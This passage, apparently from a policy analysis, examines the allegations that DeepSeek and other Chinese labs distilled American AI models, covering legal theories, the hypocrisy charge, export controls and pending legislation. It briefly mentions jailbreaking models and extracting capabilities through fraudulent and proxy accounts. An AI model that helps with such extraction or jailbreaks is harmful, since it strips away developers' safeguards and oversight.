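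Sokhansanj accepts that the legal position would be different if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but says there is no evidence of this. In its letter to Congress, however, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of extracting reasoning outputs. The published paragraph does not make clear whether the employees got complete traces or only fragments. The hidden traces of o1 look much more like a secret than its ordinary answers do, so OpenAI might have a respectable trade-secret claim if DeepSeek obtained a large number of complete traces.

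The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, concerns how people get into a system. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a system do not break this law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer in good standing who distilled a model would therefore be breaking a contract, but probably not this law.

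OpenAI would have a better case against people who came back after it had banned them. According to Variant, courts in scraping cases have accepted that returning through fake accounts can count as unauthorized access. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the people it cut off later opened other accounts. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a user who hid a Chinese location, because the user evaded a barrier but OpenAI may never have told that person to leave.

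To bring a civil claim under this law, OpenAI would also need at least $5,000 in losses. Some courts count only harm to the computers themselves, and a paying API customer causes little, if any, of that. Others also count the cost of investigating the intrusion and tightening security, and OpenAI could presumably meet that test. Prosecutors could also bring criminal charges. Sokhansanj considers this law a more promising basis for action than intellectual property law.

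### Whether OpenAI sued

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a reporter in Tokyo on 3 February 2025 that the company had "no plans to sue DeepSeek right now" and would go on building great products instead, the South China Morning Post reported. OpenAI doesn't appear to have sued DeepSeek since, but it has continued to make accusations. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had accused another Chinese company, Moonshot, of wide-scale distillation.

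As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether distilling a rival's model is lawful. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, no AI company had done more than suspend accounts to enforce its terms of use. Sokhansanj mentions one later lawsuit alleging that jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, was trade-secret theft, but the parties settled before the court reached that question.

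OpenAI's decision not to sue is weak evidence about what DeepSeek did. Even with good evidence, OpenAI might have spent years winning a judgment it couldn't collect. It might also have lost, and a ruling that its ban on competing models was unenforceable would have helped every other rival.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Many people's first reaction to the accusation was to laugh. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* laughed at some length, then argued that OpenAI had built its business on the practice it was now complaining about, taking huge amounts of other people's data, largely without authorization and in some cases against the source sites' terms. Henderson and Lemley had made the same point about AI companies in general a month earlier, writing that they trained their models on content scraped from others and then wrote terms to stop anyone from doing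 the same to them.

The charge of hypocrisy is roughly that OpenAI is badly placed to object, because it trained its own models on articles and books without asking the people who owned them. When The New York Times and a number of authors sued, OpenAI answered that this was fair use, the doctrine in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The argument is that if developers need permission to learn from other people's text, OpenAI has a much bigger problem than DeepSeek, and if they don't, it is hard to see why DeepSeek may not learn from OpenAI's text.

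The charge of hypocrisy concerns OpenAI's standing to complain. It doesn't show that DeepSeek behaved well, and it has no bearing on whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that whoever opened those accounts agreed not to build a competing model with the outputs, whereas someone who crawls a public website usually hasn't agreed to any terms. American law makes this distinction. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, a court rejected Meta's contract claim over the scraping of Facebook and Instagram because Bright Data could reach the public pages without logging in.

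However, many of the scraped sites had terms too, and some publishers had asked crawlers to stay away, often with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a crawler should leave alone. In December 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, ruled in the litigation against OpenAI that ignoring such a file doesn't violate the federal ban on circumventing digital locks (Sookman, 2025). The ruling is a legal victory for OpenAI, but it is awkward for this reply because those publishers had still refused permission, even if the law doesn't treat the file as a lock.

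The other main reply is that R1 competes with o1. It does the same job and took attention and customers from o1, whereas nobody subscribes to ChatGPT to replace a particular novel. Courts do consider competition. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware ruled that the legal-research firm Ross Intelligence could not copy Thomson Reuters' material to build a competing AI product, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. But Thomson Reuters owned a copyright in what Ross copied, and OpenAI probably owns none in its outputs. A distiller can also use OpenAI's own defence, that it learned patterns from the answers without republishing them. And the news publishers would probably say that a chatbot which answers questions about the news competes with them too.

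American courts have not settled whether training AI models on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025 one federal judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic's training was fair use. Another, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence, but said such training would be unlawful in "many circumstances" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Anthropic later settled authors' piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The Justice Department backed OpenAI against the New York Times in September 2026 (Klaassen, 2026, *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*), but the judge in that case had not ruled on fair use by 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

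Critics also point out that OpenAI's outputs are built on the disputed material. This is true, but the argument is weaker than it seems because OpenAI added a great deal of its own work. The way o1 reasons, which DeepSeek would most have wanted, probably owes less to any one newspaper or novelist than the rest of the model does. On the other hand, the people behind the suspect accounts presumably paid for their API requests, while OpenAI paid nothing for most of what it scraped.

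The charge of hypocrisy is strongest when OpenAI complains about "free-riding", as it did to Congress in 2026, because publishers make the same complaint about OpenAI. The charge is much weaker against the narrower complaint that DeepSeek's employees used false names to break an agreement. OpenAI can consistently believe that training on public text is lawful and that customers should honor their contracts.

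Distillation is also common among American companies. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distill one another's models. Musk had an interest in making the practice sound normal, but he was also admitting that his own company had done it.

Microsoft made the accusation look odder still by offering R1 to customers on its own cloud service in the same week that Bloomberg reported Microsoft's investigation. Ambuj Tewari, a statistician interviewed in the University of Michigan's *Unpacking DeepSeek*, noted the hosting and said the burden of proof was on OpenAI. Microsoft may have wanted to sell a popular model while its security team kept investigating. But it can't have thought that hosting R1 carried much legal risk, and given the copyright analysis above,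 it was probably right.

DeepSeek can't easily be accused of the same double standard, because its licence for R1 lets anyone use the model's outputs to train other models, including competing ones. The licence also limits what OpenAI could achieve by enforcing its terms against DeepSeek. If DeepSeek did train R1 on o1's outputs, other developers can now train on R1's outputs without opening an OpenAI account or agreeing to OpenAI's terms.

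## What the accusation meant for export controls and competition with China

Of the four claims about R1, the claim that it depended on OpenAI's models mattered most to policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that leading models need. Many people took R1 as proof that the restrictions had failed, because a Chinese company had roughly matched OpenAI's o1, apparently for a few million dollars, using chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the rules.

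If R1 depended on OpenAI's outputs, that conclusion is much weaker. OpenAI would have done much of the expensive work on chips that DeepSeek couldn't buy, and DeepSeek's costs would be low partly because copying is cheap. But the controls would have another gap, because a Chinese company that can't buy the best American chips could still buy answers from models running on them.

The accusation was therefore convenient for supporters of the controls, but they didn't really need it, because R1's price and hardware were weak evidence against the controls anyway.

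### What R1's price showed

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only V3's final training run. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* explains that the company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek's report on V3 acknowledged that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out what the company had paid for its chips. According to Mok, the 10,000 older Nvidia A100s that DeepSeek had bought cost close to $80 million, and unnamed experts told Reuters that the chips for earlier stages of development could have cost over $1 billion.

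DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again on H800s. That figure leaves out even more, since it doesn't include the cost of V3. Many people compared DeepSeek's figures with the billions that American companies spend on data centres, even though DeepSeek's figures cover the use of chips for training, not the cost of buying them.

In a fairer comparison, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee that V3 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training eight months earlier (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025). Training on H800s for three months would have required about 2,000 chips for V3 and about 20,000 for Claude, making V3 roughly ten times cheaper. Because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year across the industry, Fist concluded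 that V3 was impressively efficient but not too far off the trend.

The trend doesn't explain the whole tenfold saving. If costs fall fourfold in a year, they should fall by a factor of 4^(8/12), or about 2.5, in eight months. That leaves a further factor of about four, equal to another year of average progress. Some of this probably came from V3's design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Some of it may not be real, because the figure for Claude is an outside estimate. OpenAI's outputs, whether from the web or the API, could have helped too. But distillation would have to explain at most a fourfold saving, and probably less given the other explanations.

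This comparison is about V3. OpenAI has not published what o1 cost to train, so outsiders can't do the same sum for R1.

DeepSeek's use of H800s was also weaker evidence against the controls than it seemed. Nvidia designed the H800 to get around the October 2022 rules, and Washington closed the loophole a year later. R1 therefore showed what a good company could do with chips bought under the looser rules. It was too early to judge the stricter ones, because companies keep using the chips they already have. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought the controls were having an effect. In an interview published before R1, which Fist quotes, he said the company's problem had never been funding but "the embargo on high-end chips".

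### How far API access can replace chips

Even if distilling OpenAI's models contributed little to R1, distillation could still undermine chip controls in future. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. The controls are meant to preserve that advantage, but distillation lets a Chinese company get some of the benefit of American computing power without owning the chips.

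In DeepSeek's own experiment, a smaller model trained to imitate R1 did far better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power because the model must generate huge numbers of answers, many of them wrong, before training identifies what works. A model trained on a teacher model's reasoning traces can skip much of this, because the teacher's developer has already done that work.

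A company that distills another model still has to pay for a base model. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that six companies had taken billions of tokens, but even 10 billion would be less than 0.1% of the training data for DeepSeek's V3-Base. This comparison understates what distillation contributes, because a good reasoning trace improves a model far more than an average web page of the same length. But a company needs thousands of chips to build a model that can learn from those traces, and more chips to run it for customers.

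It is unclear how much computing power distillation saves between these extremes. Just Security, though it favours sanctions, accepts that outsiders can't easily measure how much a given distillation campaign improves a model, and that the gain probably varies with the ability being copied and the skill of the company copying it.

### Whether a student could overtake its teacher

A model trained only to imitate another will usually end up somewhat worse than the original. Its developer also starts late, because it can only copy models that the leading developer has already made available.

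A developer can improve on plain imitation by collecting several answers to each problem and keeping the correct ones. If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time, four attempts will include at least one correct answer about 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴), so the student can learn from better answers than the teacher typically gives. A developer can also use several teachers, perhaps one for code and another for mathematics. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of trying to take the best abilities of each leading American model.

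A student could beat any one of its teachers this way, at least on some tasks. But filtering can't produce a solution that none of the teachers finds. To get much further, the developer has to train the student to find new solutions through reinforcement learning, or invent better methods. Both take computing power, so chip controls would still matter. Distillation alone could probably keep a follower close behind the leaders, but not put it far ahead of them.

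In an interview with Johnson (2026) for *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, suggested that China might choose to stay six to twelve months behind the United States, distilling American models for 5 to 10% of what American companies spend. If the American market then faltered, China could use the money it had saved to overtake the United States.

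In this scenario, distillation only keeps China close behind. China would still need an enormous number of chips quickly to overtake anyone, so Harrigan's worry is a good argument for keeping the chip controls. The scenario also requires American companies to falter first. Distillation could contribute to that by taking their customers, but so could ordinary competition from cheap open-weight models.

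### What people wanted the government to do

The House Select Committee on the CCP wanted tighter limits on both chips and access to models. Its April 2025 report called for broader export controls and better enforcement. A year later its chairman, John Moolenaar, backed a package of bills. The committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation* describes three of them. The MATCH Act would ban sales of the most essential chipmaking equipment to China, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report export violations, and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act deals with distillation.

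The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) also treated distillation as a way around the chip controls. Its February 2026 brief recommended strengthening the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an understaffed federal agency that works on AI security. FDD's advocacy arm, FDD Action (2026), endorsed the Model Theft Act, arguing that China was distilling American models instead of training its own.

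OpenAI's requests were milder. According to Just Security, they included sharing intelligence about distillation and developing best practices for defending against it. These measures would help OpenAI protect its models without placing new obligations on the company. Just Security considers them too weak because Chinese companies would still gain a lot from distillation and risk almost nothing.

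Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thought that Washington risked overrating both distillation and export controls. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), he told the House committee that distillation campaigns were serious and that the government should prevent them, but that they could improve models only "to a limited extent". Chan pointed to original work by Chinese labs. DeepSeek, for example, had invented a more efficient form of attention (the mechanism a model uses to relate different parts of a text), which other Chinese labs had adopted.

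The NSA, CISA and FBI take nearly the opposite view, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies may have better information about how much these companies distill. But Chan's evidence is easier to check, since DeepSeek published its methods and other developers have used them. Distillation can be central to how a company keeps up without being the main reason its models are good.

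Chan also thought the chip controls had slowed Chinese AI in the short run while encouraging China to make its own chips. Chinese-made chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. Chan would keep the controls but put most of the government's effort into improving American AI.

Restrictions on distillation could also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Johnson notes that if Congress asked NIST to write guidance, NIST would first have to distinguish a distillation attack from the ordinary sharing that helps open-weight developers make progress. The bill text published by the U.S. Congress distinguishes legitimate research methods from "model extraction attacks". That distinction is easier to apply to someone who uses thousands of false accounts than to an academic who fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand answers from Claude.

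Sanctions on the Chinese companies would also affect their American users. Chan cites Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Just Security acknowledges that the strongest sanctions it proposes would disrupt businesses that have built on Chinese models, and that Beijing might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. It says the risk is worth taking, but proposes starting with lighter penalties and giving the companies a clear way to get them lifted.

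### How one company's complaint became a government position

According to Mok, President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" and also "very much a positive development", because it might deliver the same results for less money. He did not at first treat it as theft. The government did not immediately act on Sacks's accusation, which came a day after the stock market fell. According to Just Security, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked Congress in May 2025 to make it a crime to distill a model intentionally in breach of its terms of service.

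In February 2026 other American companies made complaints similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, leaving about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. According to Just Security, DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers for reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had used its models. Google also reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, including one that used 100,000 queries.

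The White House took up the complaint in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups based mostly in China of copying American models through proxy accounts and jailbreaks, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The allegation now concerned a whole industry and hardly depended on whether R1 had learned from o1. Writers at Lawfare welcomed the "fist-shaking" but doubted it would frighten Chinese labs.

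The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI added that the six companies had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness. China's commerce ministry replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article by Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies also use. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

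The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the charge of a double standard has some merit. But its reply doesn't address the false accounts, which most clearly separate the alleged campaigns from ordinary research. It is also odd to argue that everyone distills models if the allegations are groundless.

On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models. On 28 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. The story relies on unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). DeepSeek released the model in question, V4.1-Flash 1017, on 17 October. If the story is right, a Chinese company can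 now use a new American model within about six weeks of its release.

The accusations about Claude, Moonshot and GPT-6 Astra aren't evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1, because they concern later conduct, other companies or models that didn't exist in January 2025. At most they make it easier to believe that DeepSeek was willing to distill. Only the September advisory makes a direct claim about R1, and it has the date problem described earlier.

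OpenAI has meanwhile broadened its argument. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, presents distillation as a matter of safety and national security. OpenAI and Just Security both worry that a student model can acquire a teacher model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. This argument is more serious than "free-riding", and it would apply even if OpenAI lost no money.

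### Where the rules stand in December 2026

No American law or regulation appears to ban distillation as such. The proposal that has gone furthest is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the State Department publish a list of foreign groups that extract abilities from closed American models. The government could then sanction those groups or add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would require exporters to get a licence before selling them controlled technology.

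The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) gives the date of the committee's decision as 22 April and estimates that the law would require $35 million in spending through 2031. The bill doesn't seem to have advanced since. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

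| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Name foreign distillers and allow sanctions against them | Approved by a House committee in April 2026, apparently not yet law |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Proposed in October 2026, apparently not yet law |
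| Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List | Require a licence for exports of controlled technology to DeepSeek | Approved by an interagency panel, but on hold as of June 2026 |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas data centres | Restrict AI chip sales that could help Chinese companies train models abroad | Issued in November 2026 |

The administration held off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

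The US has both tightened and loosened its chip controls. In January 2026 the administration made it easier for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H800, by considering applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. It is somewhat awkward to relax the controls while complaining that distillation gets around them.

The government tightened export controls again in November, when the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring new licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would divert them. The rule also requires data centres and exporters to check whether Chinese companies own or control their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). On 24 November the department added seven Southeast Asian companies,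 including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List over suspected chip diversion (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*).

Export controls on chips wouldn't stop anyone from opening an API account under a false name. Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List probably wouldn't either, since OpenAI already refuses to serve customers in China. A listing would mainly punish DeepSeek by making it harder to get the chips it needs to train a model on any outputs it collects.
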